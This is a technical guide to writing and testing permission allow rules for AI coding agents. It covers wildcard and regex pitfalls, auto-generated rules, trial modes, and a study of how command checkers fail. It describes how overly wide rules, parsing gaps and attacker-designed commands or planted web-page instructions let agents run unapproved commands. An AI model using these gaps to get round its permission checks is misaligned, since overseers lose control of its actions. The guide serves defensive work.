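**Upper and lower case.** Zed ignores case when matching rules unless the user sets `case_sensitive` to true. Many programs have options that differ only in case. For example, `git branch -d` deletes a branch only if git finds it has been merged, while `git branch -D` deletes it regardless. A case-insensitive rule that allows `git branch -d` therefore also allows `git branch -D`.

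Many regex engines backtrack, which means they try one way to match the text, then go back and try another if it fails. When a pattern has a repetition inside a repetition, such as `(a+)*`, the number of ways can grow exponentially. A run of n letters can be divided into consecutive groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so 30 letters give about 537 million, and an engine may try all of them before concluding that the text doesn't match. The agent's commands may contain text from a stranger's web page, which could trigger this backtracking, and a matcher that hangs will stop the session.

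OpenSSF recommends using an engine that never backtracks, or writing patterns in which the next character always determines how the match continues. The Rust library doesn't backtrack, while the standard Java and JavaScript engines do. The team's digit rule is safe in all of them because it has only one repetition, followed by the end of the string. Limiting the length also helps. For example, `[0-9]{1,6}` matches a number of up to six digits. If a harness stops a slow match after a time limit, it should ask the user.

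### Why limiting arguments by text is fragile

The number in `gh pr view 7888` is easy to match because it has one meaning and can be written in few ways. Web addresses are harder. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of the rule `curl http://github.com/ *`, which is meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub. The rule misses requests that put an option before the address, use `https`, reach GitHub through a redirect from another site, or store the address in a variable first.

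Those four are misses, and in an allow rule each miss causes a prompt. Because of the space before the `*`, the rule covers only GitHub's front page, so it also prompts for the address of an individual project, which its author meant to allow. A worse fault is that the rule allows too much. The `*` accepts whatever follows the address, and `curl` can take several addresses in one command and has options that upload files, so the rule allows some requests that nobody would have approved.

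A more careful regex would fix part of this by requiring `https`, anchoring the pattern at the end of the command and listing the permitted characters. But it would still check only the command's text, which doesn't determine where the request ends up. If the program follows redirects, the server that answers can send it to another site.

The shell causes similar trouble because it changes a command after the harness has checked it. It replaces an unquoted `*` with the names of matching files, and a file name that begins with a hyphen can then act as an option. Claude Code in Manual mode therefore asks before running `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted wildcard, even in their read-only forms. It runs `wc -l src/*.py` without asking because `wc` only counts and has no option that writes anything.

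The remedy is to check the address in a tool that takes an address as input. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and letting the agent use Claude Code's WebFetch tool, whose rules name a domain. Claude Code extracts the host name from the address and compares only that with the rule, so the protocol and the rest of the address don't affect the match. Wildcards in these rules are also stricter. The rule `example.*` matches `example.org`, but its wildcard can't match a dot, so it doesn't cover a longer name that an attacker could register.

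Denying `curl` doesn't block all network access, because a script can also open a connection. If the limit has to hold, Anthropic recommends adding the sandbox's list of permitted sites, which applies however the command is written. A hook that extracts the address from the command is another option, but it has to parse everything the rule failed to parse.

The same reasoning applies to file paths. In Claude Code, the `*` in `pytest tests/*.py` matches spaces and options as well as file names, so the rule covers much more than the test files in that folder. In Zed, the team could write `^pytest tests/[a-z0-9_]+\.py$`. The character class excludes spaces, hyphens, slashes and dots, so the command can't include an option, a second file or a path that leads out of the folder. The pattern also doesn't match files in subfolders, so the team will have to accept approval prompts for those or add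 another rule. Neither rule limits what a test does once it runs.

### Programs that run other programs

Some programs take another command as an argument. A wildcard after the name of such a program removes nearly all the protection of an allowlist, even though it is correctly placed after the first word.

Among commands that run other commands, developers most often use package and environment runners such as `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`. The wildcard in `devbox run *` matches any complete command, including Anthropic's example of one that deletes the current folder, even though the rule has the same program, subcommand and wildcard form as the prefix rules for `gh`. Each inner command therefore needs its own rule, such as `devbox run npm test`.

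Claude Code protects users from some rules of this kind. In Manual mode, it ignores prefix rules for `watch`, `setsid`, `ionice` and `flock`, which all start another command, and asks the user for approval instead. It does the same for `find` commands that write files, run a program or use `-delete`. A user who needs one of these commands regularly can write an exact rule for it. For example, an exact rule for `find build -type f -delete` lets the agent delete build output from that one folder, but not files from any other.

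`xargs` builds commands from a list of items. If it has no options, Claude Code matches rules against the inner command, so a rule for `grep` covers `xargs grep pattern`. With any option, Claude Code treats the whole line as an `xargs` command, and a rule for the inner command no longer applies. A wildcard rule for `xargs` itself would be as wide as one for `devbox run`.

OpenAI describes special treatment in Codex only for shells such as `bash`, so a prefix for any other runner should include the inner command and its subcommand. Even then, the prefix allows any further arguments, and the matching command runs outside the sandbox.

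Interpreters such as Python and Node are worse still, because their arguments can include code to run. A pattern can limit the characters in a short piece of code, but matching it doesn't show what the code does. Joshi notes that a harness doesn't read code passed on the command line, and that in the most permissive mode only the sandbox and the hard refusals can stop that code. An exact rule for a named script is defensible if the agent can't edit the script or the files it loads. Otherwise the user should leave interpreters off the list and answer the approval prompts, or rely on a sandbox.

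A few less obvious programs also belong in this group. Git, for example, can run programs named in a repository's configuration. Joshi says that before treating `git status` or `git log` as read-only, a harness should check that no option points git at a different folder or configuration, that the same line doesn't change directory or create git's own storage files, and that the folder doesn't already contain such files in an unexpected place. No allow pattern for `git status *` covers all these checks, which is a reason to leave such commands to the harness's built-in list if it has one.

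The manual is the best place to check whether a program belongs here. The relevant options are those that load a configuration file or whose descriptions mention a command, program, hook, pager or editor. If the program has one, its rule should not allow arbitrary arguments at the end.

### Matching the form to the variation

A rule also has to be easy to read, because someone will have to review it months later. Regexes are hard to read. OpenSSF cites a 2019 survey in which 47% of developers wrongly believed that regex notation is the same everywhere, and 94% reused patterns written earlier or elsewhere. OpenSSF also found that an entry in MITRE's catalogue recommended `$` for Perl, where it doesn't mark the end of the text. The sudo post that recommends regexes says that its author dislikes them, because an expression can become hard to understand by the next day.

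Five exact rules take a few seconds to read, while a regex that replaces them may take several minutes and a test to check. This is a reason to keep exact rules for longer than matching alone would justify. The regex is worth the extra effort when the values keep changing, as pull request numbers do, but not for a fixed list of four branches.

The table gives the narrowest form that handles each kind of variation. If a harness doesn't support that form, the team can use a set of exact rules, a hook or the next wider form. The team should judge the wider form by every command it would allow.

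| What varies | Narrowest adequate form | Remaining risk | Ease of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Exact rule | The same text may do something else later | Very easy |
| A few known values | One exact rule each, or alternatives in one place of a prefix | Alternatives in two places combine; a Codex prefix stays open at the end | Easy |
| A number | Regex with both anchors and digits only | Any item with a number, including text planted by a stranger | Fairly easy |
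| A file in one folder | Regex with both anchors and a class without spaces, slashes, dots or hyphens | The file's contents, if the command runs them | Moderate |
| Options of a command that only displays | Word prefix, or a glob with a space before the final `*` | Options that read from elsewhere or write to a file | Easy to read, but the reviewer needs the manual |
| A web address | Domain rule for a fetch tool, backed by the sandbox's network list | Planted instructions on a permitted site | Easy |
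| The command inside a runner | Exact rule with the runner and the inner command | The inner command's own effects | Easy |
| Code given to an interpreter | No allow rule | Repeated prompts, which people stop reading | Nothing to review |

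## What agents and log-reading tools suggest

A team can match rules to commands this carefully only if it writes the rules itself. Many allow rules instead come from an option on an approval prompt or from a list that a tool drafted from old sessions. Both methods save typing but tend to produce wildcards.

### The offer at the first approval

Claude Code offers to save `npm test *` the first time someone approves `npm test`, before there is a second run to show whether the arguments vary. Anthropic explains that a prompt includes such an option only if it can show everything the option would allow. Otherwise the user can approve the command once or add a rule by hand. This limit is sensible, but for a wildcard the prompt shows only the pattern, not the additional commands it would allow.

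OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, does much the same. In an example from OpenCode's *Permissions*, a user answers "Allow always" to `git status --short`, and OpenCode may save `git status *`. The saved rule lasts across sessions and applies to the whole project. According to OpenCode's older documentation, an "always" answer lasted only until the session ended, which limited the harm from a hasty approval. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues studied the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026) and found that Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, now keeps such approvals across sessions too.

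Codex sometimes proposes a prefix when a command needs to leave the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to review the prefix carefully before accepting it, but doesn't say how Codex decides how many words of the command to keep, so users have to judge each proposal themselves.

| Harness | What the prompt offers | Where the saved rule applies | How to get an exact rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `npm test *` for `npm test` | One user, one repository | Answer "Yes", then add `npm test` in the `/permissions` dialog |
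| OpenCode | `git status *` for `git status --short` | One project | Answer "Allow once", then add the full command to the configuration file, below any general ask rule, because the last match wins |
| Codex | Sometimes a prefix | All the user's projects, outside the sandbox | Decline the prefix and write one that contains the whole command |

In the invented team's log, all 110 runs of `npm test` have the same text, so an exact rule would have prevented as many prompts as the wider rule `npm test *`.

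Widening a rule reduces prompts only where commands vary. If the team had saved a rule at every first approval, exact rules would have led to at most 130 prompts, one for each distinct string, or 6.5 per session. Rules that keep the program and subcommand and end in an asterisk would have led to 46, or 2.3 per session. Six of those are for the named families and 40 are for the unrelated commands, assuming no two unrelated commands share a subcommand.

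The difference is up to 84 prompts over 20 sessions. Up to 43 of them come from `gh pr view`, where the team decided that a wider rule was acceptable. Another 29 come from `pytest` and 12 from `git push`, which the team keeps set to ask. The team could therefore avoid about half of these prompts by widening only the `gh pr view` rule. Saving a wide rule at every first approval would also leave 40 wildcards on the list for commands that were never used again.

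Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk* argues that widening the allowlist makes the remaining prompts meaningful again, which is a better reason to widen it than saving clicks. Yan's experiment did not support that idea.

### OpenCode's word-count table

OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries to decide how many leading words of an approved command to keep in the saved rule. It uses the longest entry that matches the start of the command, and the rule accepts anything after the kept words. `git` has the value 2, so approving one commit saves `git commit *`. `npm run` has its own entry with the value 3, so the rule for `npm run dev` includes the script's name. Without that entry, the value 2 for `npm` would apply, and the rule would allow every script in the project.

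| Command approved | Words kept | Saved rule | What else the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls my-bucket` | 3 | `aws s3 ls *` | Listing other storage buckets |
| `npm run dev` | 3 | `npm run dev *` | Other arguments to the same script |
| `git checkout main` | 2 | `git checkout *` | Discarding uncommitted edits |
| `docker run nginx` | 2 | `docker run *` | Any container image, with any of the user's folders attached |
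| `rm file.txt` | 1 | `rm *` | Deleting anything the user can delete |

The last row is alarming. If an agent keeps making temporary files and the user picks "Allow always" when it asks to delete one, the user has approved every later deletion in the project. An exact rule would have covered only `file.txt`.

A language model wrote the table, and the prompt is included in the code change that introduced it, OpenCode's *add command-aware permission request system to allow granular approval of tool usage*. The model had to give the number of words that make up the "human-understandable command", and the prompt doesn't mention harm. By that standard, `rm` and `ls` would both get a 1, because one word is enough to tell a reader what each does. The table is therefore a poor guide to what an agent may do without asking, though it would work well for labelling commands on a screen.

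Programs missing from the table are also a problem, because OpenCode's documentation says that their rules keep only the first word. `pytest` and `node` have no entries, so approving one test file would save a rule for every `pytest` command, and approving one script would save a rule for every `node` command. In the original code change, the function kept the whole command for an unlisted program, but the accompanying test expected only the first word. Keeping the whole command is safer because it is close to an exact match.

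According to the documentation, options don't count as words in the prefix, but the original function doesn't skip them. Unless some other part of the program removes them first, approving `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` would save `gh pr --repo *`, because the prefix length for `gh` is 3. That rule omits `view`, so it would also let the agent merge pull requests.

Other parts of the design are careful. OpenCode parses each line properly and applies saved rules to every command in it separately, and a saved approval never overrides a deny rule that the user has configured. A saved approval presumably overrides an ask rule, unlike in Claude Code, since otherwise "Allow always" would have no effect. An OpenCode user who wants `rm` or `git push` never to run without a prompt must therefore either set a deny rule or never choose "Allow always" for them. Barbaste and colleagues found no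 list of dangerous commands or risk classifier in OpenCode that would catch such a mistake.

### Claude Code's log reader

A tool that waits for a log before it suggests anything should do better than a prompt that widens after one approval. Claude Code includes one, `/fewer-permission-prompts`. Anthropic describes it as a skill that scans transcripts for common read-only shell and MCP calls and adds a prioritised allowlist to the project's `.claude/settings.json`. (A skill is a set of written instructions for the model, and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools.)

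Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, describes a skill that reads up to 50 of the most recent sessions across all the user's projects and counts shell and MCP calls. It drops calls that change something, that could run arbitrary code, or that Claude Code already allows. It then shows up to 20 of the remaining calls that occur at least three times, in order of frequency, and merges them into the settings file.

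Three uses of a command are almost no evidence that it is safe, so the filters have to provide the protection. Two published runs give some idea of how strict the filters are.

The first was on a project with services in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The skill listed five candidates and kept two. It dropped `dotnet --version` and a use of `lsof`, which had each occurred only twice. It also dropped a TypeScript check, `npx tsc --noEmit`, despite its four occurrences, because `npx` can download and run any package. That is stricter than necessary, but the developer can still add an exact rule for the whole command by hand.

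The skill's filter for read-only commands kept two rules that also match commands with other effects. One allows `curl -s http://localhost:8000/*`, which is meant for health checks on a local service. It has the same fault as the GitHub rule for `curl` discussed earlier, so the agent could add a second address or upload a file. The other allows a `kubectl port-forward` command, which opens a tunnel to a service in the cluster, followed by any further options, including one that makes the tunnel reachable from other machines. The log contained only four uses of one rule and three of the other, which a few exact rules would have covered.

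In Masaoka's run, the skill counted 565 shell calls and 52 MCP calls but suggested no shell rules. Claude Code already allowed the frequent searches with `grep`, `find` and `ls`. The skill excluded `python3` and `docker exec` because they can run arbitrary code, and `mkdir` and `rm` because they change files. It added four rules, all for MCP tools that look up documentation.

Those four are low-risk, though an MCP allow rule covers a whole tool. Claude Code skips any MCP rule in a settings file if the rule includes a limit on the tool's input, so the agent can now send any query text to those documentation services without asking.

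Finding nothing in 565 calls isn't necessarily a failure, because transcripts record every call, including those that didn't trigger a permission prompt. The script in stephenfeather's *Claude Code Permission Tuner* counts logged permission prompts instead, which is closer to what a user wants to reduce. But it groups them by the permission that Claude Code suggested, so its totals are for the wide rule and don't show how many different commands were grouped under it.

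Limiting the skill to read-only commands also limits how much it can help. In the invented team's log, 300 of the 400 approvals are for npm scripts, `pytest` and `git push`. The skill should exclude all of these, since they run project code or send data elsewhere. At best, it would suggest a rule for `gh pr view` and save the team three prompts per session. Exact rules for the three npm commands would have saved more than eleven. A log reader of this kind therefore supplements exact rules for the team's own scripts, which somebody has to judge individually.

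Leaving out commands that never prompt is also a good decision because a wide allow rule could remove prompts for other forms of the same commands. Of the twelve allow rules in Atomic Object's sample, ten are for commands such as `cat` and `git diff`, whose read-only forms Claude Code now runs without asking. Claude Code still prompts for some forms of these commands, such as `git` with an unquoted wildcard, and a wide allow rule would presumably remove only those prompts.

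### Every's optimizer and the rule for Node

Every, which publishes a collection of skills for coding agents, used to offer a log reader with looser standards. skills.sh's *Claude Permissions Optimizer* gives its full instructions. A script reads the most recent 500 sessions or the last 30 days, whichever is less. It drops commands that existing rules cover or that were used fewer than five times, turns the rest into patterns, and classes each pattern as safe, worth reviewing or dangerous. The model presents the safe patterns as recommendations and is instructed not to reclassify anything.

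They also include a sample report. The script has found 312 distinct commands in 24 sessions. Existing rules cover 245 of them, 61 are too rare, and six remain. Under "Safe to auto-allow" the report lists three patterns:

- `bun test *`, with 23 uses in eight sessions
- `bun run *`, with 18 uses
- `node *`, with 12 uses in five sessions

Bun and Node both run JavaScript. The rule `node *` approves any script, including one the agent just wrote, and any code typed directly into the command. The optimizer's final step passes Node a line of code this way to check that the settings file is valid. Yet the same report blocks `eval *`, which runs any text after it as a shell command, for "Arbitrary code execution".

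The sample illustrates the format, so it doesn't prove that the script classed Node as safe in real use. But a hurried reader would probably accept that line, because the pattern is frequent, comes from several sessions, and has a safety label.

Twelve uses in five sessions show only that the agent often runs Node, and each use could have run a different script. The label is based on the program's name, although the harm depends on the arguments that follow it. When the optimizer turned commands into patterns, it discarded the file names, which were the only part that identified what ran. If all twelve uses ran the same script, say `node scripts/check.js`, an exact rule would have saved just as many prompts. It would also have led the reviewer to the right question, which is whether the agent can edit that script.

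The optimizer's measure of success also favours wide rules. Just before asking the user to decide, the model states the coverage in one sentence, such as "Adding 22 rules would bring your allowlist coverage from 65% to 93%." These percentages count each distinct command once, however often it prompted. The invented team's three exact npm rules would therefore cover only about 2% of the distinct commands (3 of up to 130), although they account for 57.5% of the approvals. `gh pr view *` would cover up to a third of the distinct commands with only 15% of the approvals. The user can then apply all the rules to their own settings, apply them all to the project, or skip. To leave out `node *`, they have to type their own answer.

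Every's *compound-engineering-v2.67.0* (2026) removed the optimizer in April in favour of Anthropic's skill, then called `/less-permission-prompts`. The criteria in the published runs exclude interpreters and package runners, so the skill should reject both `node *` and `bun run *`.

### Reviewing a proposal

Log-reading tools also rely on their logs being trustworthy. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-permissions-optimizer* (2026), an automated audit of Every's tool, notes that old transcripts may contain untrusted text, with nothing to separate it from the rest and only a set of regular expressions to filter it. The audit still rated the tool safe. Two days later, Gen Agent Trust Hub rated the tool a medium risk and added that the transcripts can include private source code. Neither rating is much help in judging a particular rule, so the person who accepts the rule has to check it.

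A minimum count is no defence against planted instructions, because a command that they led the agent to repeat looks like the user's habit. Five questions cover this and the other problems above:

1. Which sessions do the counts come from? Uses from unattended runs, or from sessions with prompts switched off, show no one's consent. It also matters whether the tool counted commands or prompts, and whether all the uses came from one afternoon.
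2. Where will the rule apply? Claude Code's skill reads sessions from every project and writes to one, so a command that was routine in another repository can end up on this project's list. A rule in the user's own settings applies everywhere, including in projects the user hasn't started yet.
3. Which commands will the rule newly allow? The reviewer should look at the original commands behind the pattern and then find the most harmful command that it also matches. If a few exact rules would cover the originals, they are the better choice.
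4. Is the settings file shared or personal? `.claude/settings.json` normally goes into version control, so a rule there reaches every teammate who trusts the project, and anyone who can read the repository can read the rule. A personal rule belongs in `.claude/settings.local.json`.
5. Could an outsider have influenced the logged text? The reviewer should check what the agent had read before it first proposed the command. If that included a web page, an issue or a file from a stranger, those uses shouldn't count towards the minimum.

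Slides from UT Austin recommend adding allow rules one at a time, and only when you can say why skipping the prompt is safe. That rules out an "apply all" button. Software can help with the third question. For example, Apache Magpie has a tool that checks an existing list for forbidden wildcards, but such checks can't determine what a project's own scripts do.

Both rules from the Kubernetes project would change under this review. The `curl` rule fails on the third question, and an exact rule for each health-check address would replace it. The tunnel rule also fails on the third question, because of the options it leaves open. It has a problem with the fourth question too, because it names an internal service and would publish that name to everyone who can read the repository. An exact version in the developer's personal file would solve both problems.

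## Testing a wider rule before it takes effect

Running a draft rule on actual commands before it can approve anything shows what it matches more reliably than reading the pattern does. The published samples with a missing anchor or a stray space show that people can miss such errors when reading. The team can start with quick tests on a few examples it writes itself, then on the old log, and then on the options in the program's manual. A slower trial period follows, in which the harness records what the rule would have decided but still asks for approval.

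### Examples that must and must not match

The team should write its examples before the pattern, because someone looking at a finished pattern tends to think of commands it handles well. The examples that must not match should closely resemble acceptable commands. `gh pr merge 7888` differs from an acceptable command by one word, so it is a much harder test of the pattern than `rm`.

Codex can store these examples inside the rule. OpenAI illustrates this with a rule that makes Codex ask before it runs `gh pr view` outside the sandbox. An allow rule for the invented team could look like this:

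```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888", "gh pr view 7900 --comments"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 7888", "gh pr list"],
)
```

Codex checks the examples whenever it loads the rules. If a teammate shortens the pattern to `gh pr`, both commands under `not_match` will match it, and the check will fail. Another team might want different examples. OpenAI's rules for its own engineers cover `gh pr view` and `gh pr list` with a single pattern, so `gh pr list` would belong under `match` there.

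The two fields test one pattern, and they would pass even if some other rule allowed merging. The `codex execpolicy check` command tests several rules together, including a draft in a separate file that Codex doesn't use yet:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  --rules draft.rules -- gh pr merge 7888
```

The output gives the strictest decision and every rule that matched. For a merge, the team hopes to see an empty list of rules and no decision. Codex may still run an unmatched command inside the sandbox without prompting.

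Some `not_match` examples can't pass however the team words the prefix, because a Codex prefix accepts anything after its last word. Adding `gh pr view --repo other/project 7888`, for instance, makes the check fail. Before deleting the example, the team has to decide whether it can accept commands like this one. If it can't, it should go back to listing individual numbers.

### Replaying the log

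A replay checks every command in the approval log twice, once under the current rules and once with the draft rule added, and lists the commands whose decision changed. The team should use the harness's own checker if it can, because a script that imitates the checker may split commands differently.

The replay must not run anything. If a script pastes a logged line such as `git status && npm test` after the `--` in a call to a command-line checker, the shell ends the check at `&&` and runs `npm test`. The script should pass each command as an argument list instead.

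In the invented log, adding `gh pr view *` to the three npm rules changes 60 of the 400 approvals from "ask" to "allow". Those 60 contain at most 44 different commands, which someone can read in a few minutes. If any of them isn't a `gh pr view` command, the pattern is wrong. The replay should also include commands that people refused. If the draft would allow even one of those, that is reason enough to pause and investigate.

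The test should compare final decisions as well as matches. In Junie's command-line version or Gemini CLI, a new allow rule can override an ask rule, so the list may contain commands that the team had deliberately kept on "ask".

A replay gives the same results for two rules that differ only on commands the agent has never proposed. Every `gh pr view` command in the invented log ends in a plain number, so the regex `^gh pr view [0-9]+$` changes the same 60 decisions as the much wider `gh pr view *`.

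### Options the agent hasn't used

The program's manual lists the missing commands. According to the manual, `gh pr view` accepts a pull request's number, branch or full web address. An address can point to a different repository, so a rule that excludes `--repo` doesn't necessarily keep the agent in one repository. The manual also lists `-R` as a short form of `--repo`, and a pattern that checks only for the long form would miss it.

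The tester writes at least one command for each spelling of each option and adds it to one of the two lists of examples. This includes harmless options such as `--comments`, because they show where the rule will still cause prompts. For a program with a hundred options, it is best to start with those that write files, load configuration or run another program. The tester only needs the checker's decision and never has to run the commands.

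### A trial that still asks

During a trial, the harness checks each new command against the draft rule and logs the result, but does not act on it. People see the same prompts as before, and unlike audit mode in Windows App Control, the trial does not allow any extra commands to run.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes such a trial in AgentCore, an Amazon service that controls which tools an agent may call. The service evaluates a trial policy on every request alongside the active ones but never enforces its result. It counts "decision flips", the requests whose outcome the trial policy would have changed. AWS recommends collecting days or weeks of real traffic to choose a content filter's threshold. After the trial, the user can make the policy active, and can later return it to trial mode without deleting it.

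AWS treats a sustained count of zero flips as the main sign that a policy is ready, because it means the policy won't block current traffic. That makes sense for a rule that forbids something, but an allow rule with zero flips would save no prompts. Each flip for an allow rule is a command that would have run without a prompt, so someone has to read all of them.

A Claude Code user can get the same effect with a hook. The hook applies the team's regex, writes "would allow" and the session identifier to a file, and returns no decision, so the remaining checks proceed as usual. If the trial goes well, the team changes the hook to return "allow" without changing the tested pattern. In Codex, a rough equivalent is to give the draft rule the decision `prompt` and change it to `allow` after the trial. Codex may show a rule's `justification` text in the prompt, so including the word "trial" in that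 text would help people recognise these requests.

Testing several draft rules at once can miss their combined effect, because AWS evaluates each trial policy separately. Suppose a team copies this design for shell commands and drafts rules for `gh pr view` and `pytest`. The line `gh pr view 7888 && pytest tests/test_login.py` runs without a prompt only if both commands are allowed. Neither draft alone changes whether the line needs a prompt, so the trial records no change, even though adopting both rules would remove the prompt. The team can avoid this by also testing the two drafts together.

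### When to end the trial

The team should decide in advance how long the trial will last and what would count as failure. A sensible test is to fail the rule at the first flip that shouldn't run without asking, and to pass it if the planned number of sessions is complete and someone has read every flip and found none like that.

The right length depends on how rare a surprise the team wants to catch. If some unexpected kind of command turns up in a share f of sessions, a trial of n independent sessions will include it at least once with probability

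1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a kind of command occurs in one session in ten, a ten-session trial has a 65% chance of including it, and a 29-session trial has a 95% chance. At three `gh pr view` commands per session, the team would answer about 87 prompts during the longer trial that the rule would have prevented. No practical trial can be relied on to reveal a command that appears once in a thousand sessions, so the team has to look for those in the manual.

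A failed trial should lead to a narrower rule rather than a rerun. If an unwanted command occurs in one session in ten, a ten-session trial has a 35% chance of missing it. Running the same trial three times without changing the rule raises the chance of at least one pass to 72%. If the draft rule doesn't change the decision on any command during the trial, the team can drop it, since it would only add maintenance.

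### Measuring the two errors

Comparing several candidate rules requires a set of commands that somebody has labelled as harmless or unwanted. Two measures then describe each rule:

share of needless prompts = harmless commands that still prompt ÷ all harmless commands

over-allows = number of unwanted commands that run without a prompt

Suppose the invented team labels fourteen commands, eight as harmless and six as unwanted. Four of the harmless commands view pull requests 7888, 7891, 7900 and 8012, and two view 7888 with `--comments` or `--json title`. The other two are `gh pr view` alone, which shows the current branch's pull request, and `gh pr view login-fix`. Three of the unwanted commands view a pull request from another repository, using `--repo`, `-R` or a web address, and the other three merge, close or edit pull request 7888.

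The team tests five rules. One is a longer regex, `^gh pr view( [0-9]+)?( --comments| --json [A-Za-z,]+)?$`, which makes the number optional and allows one of two display options at the end.

| Rule | Harmless commands that prompt | Unwanted commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for 7888 and 7891 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0 |
| `^gh pr view [0-9]+$` | 4 of 8 (50%) | 0 |
| The longer regex | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 0 |
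| `gh pr view *` | 0 of 8 | 3 |
| `gh pr *` | 0 of 8 | 6 |

The short regex would have removed all 60 approval prompts in the log, since every one was for a plain number. The longer regex looks much better on the set, but the set counts each command once, however often the agent uses it. The team should probably adopt the short regex, which is easier to review, and reconsider if the agent starts asking for comments.

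Over-allows are better reported as a count, because the percentage depends on how many bad commands the tester thought of. `gh pr view *` allows three of the six unwanted commands, or 50%. Adding ten more commands that merge or close a pull request, all of which the rule blocks, would lower that to 19% without making the rule any safer.

The labels should come from someone who has the manual open and time to think. Clicks on approval prompts are a poor substitute. Wauters (2026) reports in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* that the average player of a browser game about approving agent commands missed a third of the threats.

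The measures also have to apply to individual commands, because counting whole tasks can make a checker look far more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues tested a guard model called TS-Guard on dangerous tasks paired with harmless versions. It blocked at least one command in 86.8% of tasks, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It also blocked that same command in 8.8% of the harmless versions.

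### The two errors in real products

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) measured both errors in eight coding agents in November 2026. Li configured each product with the same read-only policy, as far as its rule syntax allowed, and ran its unmodified checker on a set of commands. The policy permits 18 programs for inspecting files and text, six read-only `git` subcommands, and restricted uses of `find` and `sed`.

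The set has 161 read-only commands and 316 others. Li started with 184 read-only candidates and removed 20 fragments that couldn't run by themselves and three that used macOS-only options. The labels record whether a command is read-only, not whether it is dangerous. Many developers would allow some of the 316, and a command that reads a password file could count as read-only because Li's study leaves out data leaks.

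| Product | Read-only commands that prompted | Other commands allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 23.0% | 2 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.4% | 2 |
| Continue | 11.2% | 18 |
| Gemini CLI | 3.7% | 39 |
| OpenCode | 2.5% | 48 |
| Roo Code | 2.5% | 12 |
| Qwen Code | 1.9% | 53 |

The eighth product, Cline, prompted for none of the 161 and allowed 219 of the others, but Li tested its standard check without a matching policy, so those figures aren't comparable.

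The table shows a trade-off, since the two products with the fewest over-allows prompted most often. But a product can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. Roo Code had fewer over-allows than Continue, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and it prompted no more often than any of them. Mistral Vibe had as many over-allows as Codex but prompted less often.

Roo Code's good result doesn't extend to commands an attacker designed. On a separate set of 968 such commands, it allowed 45.9% under the same policy, while Gemini CLI allowed 4.2%. Testing a rule only on ordinary commands therefore shows little about how it handles planted instructions.

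### Running exactly what the checker approved

Li traces most of the over-allows in the attack tests to two causes: a checker and a shell can parse the same command differently, and a permitted program can have effects that the rule's author didn't expect. The paper's proposed checker, ShellPlan, addresses both.

ShellPlan reads the command once and turns it into a plan, which lists each program with its arguments, variable settings and redirections. If the command uses shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, it asks for approval. Otherwise it checks the plan against the policy and then starts the programs directly, without passing any text to a shell that would interpret the command again. Variables and file-name wildcards can still change the arguments just before a program starts, so ShellPlan checks the arguments again at that point.

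For each program, ShellPlan also has a list of permitted options and a limit on how many file names the program may take. It asks for approval for everything else. These lists cover 20 common programs and six `git` subcommands. Before running `git`, ShellPlan also checks the repository's configuration, because the configuration can specify other programs for `git` to start. ShellPlan always asks for approval before running interpreters such as Python.

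Much of ShellPlan's protection comes from its option lists. Li collected 55 cases in which a permitted program changes a file or starts another program. An early version of ShellPlan without option lists allowed 32 of them, and the finished version allowed none. Mistral Vibe, which has handwritten guards against particular uses of 15 programs, allowed 20 of the cases. The invented team's longer regex applies the same principle to a single command by allowing only two display options, so that anything else triggers a prompt.

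On the labelled set, ShellPlan prompted for 12 of the 161 read-only commands (7.5%) and allowed none of the other 316. The set is somewhat biased towards ShellPlan because Li wrote the option lists for the same programs that the test policy permits.

To test how ShellPlan affects ordinary work, Li had ten models attempt ten harmless tasks each, with nobody available to approve commands. They completed 93 of the 100 tasks without a checker and 74 with ShellPlan. Most of the difference came from tasks that deliberately asked for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support, where completions fell from 40 to 25. On standard development tasks, they fell only from 53 to 49. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their standard tasks with ShellPlan, while the four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 tasks overall, down from 33. None of 90 attempted attacks succeeded with ShellPlan, compared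 with 62 without a checker.

ShellPlan stopped at least one command in 54 of the harmless runs, but the agents still finished 36 of them, often by rewriting the command. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example from OpenAI, in which the agent found a safer way to continue after four of seven refusals. If a person had been there to approve commands, many of the unfinished tasks would have led to extra prompts instead of failing.

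Li also tested ShellPlan on recorded agent sessions, with a protocol fixed in advance. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only steps (about 75%), and Codex approved 73.0%. ShellPlan would have prompted for approval on the other 25% or so, far more than the 7.5% on the labelled set. In 12 sessions from another agent system, OpenHands, it approved none of the 108 read-only steps, because every command began by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. That limitation and one missing program, the line-numbering tool `nl`, explain nearly 90% of the unnecessary requests, and both look fairly easy to fix.

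Other limits are harder to remove. Li's proof that approved commands stay within bounds assumes that the listed programs behave as described and that the programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy. Li tested ShellPlan on Linux with one version of Bash. In a few cases, its output differed from Bash's or it failed to recognise an unusual `git` folder. Teams can't use ShellPlan yet because Li plans to release it after the vendors have had 90 days to fix the faults in their products.

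The proof also does not cover programs that run project code. When Li changed the policy to permit `pytest`, ShellPlan approved 398 commands in the recorded sessions, and 44 of them, all test runs, had effects that the read-only policy forbids.
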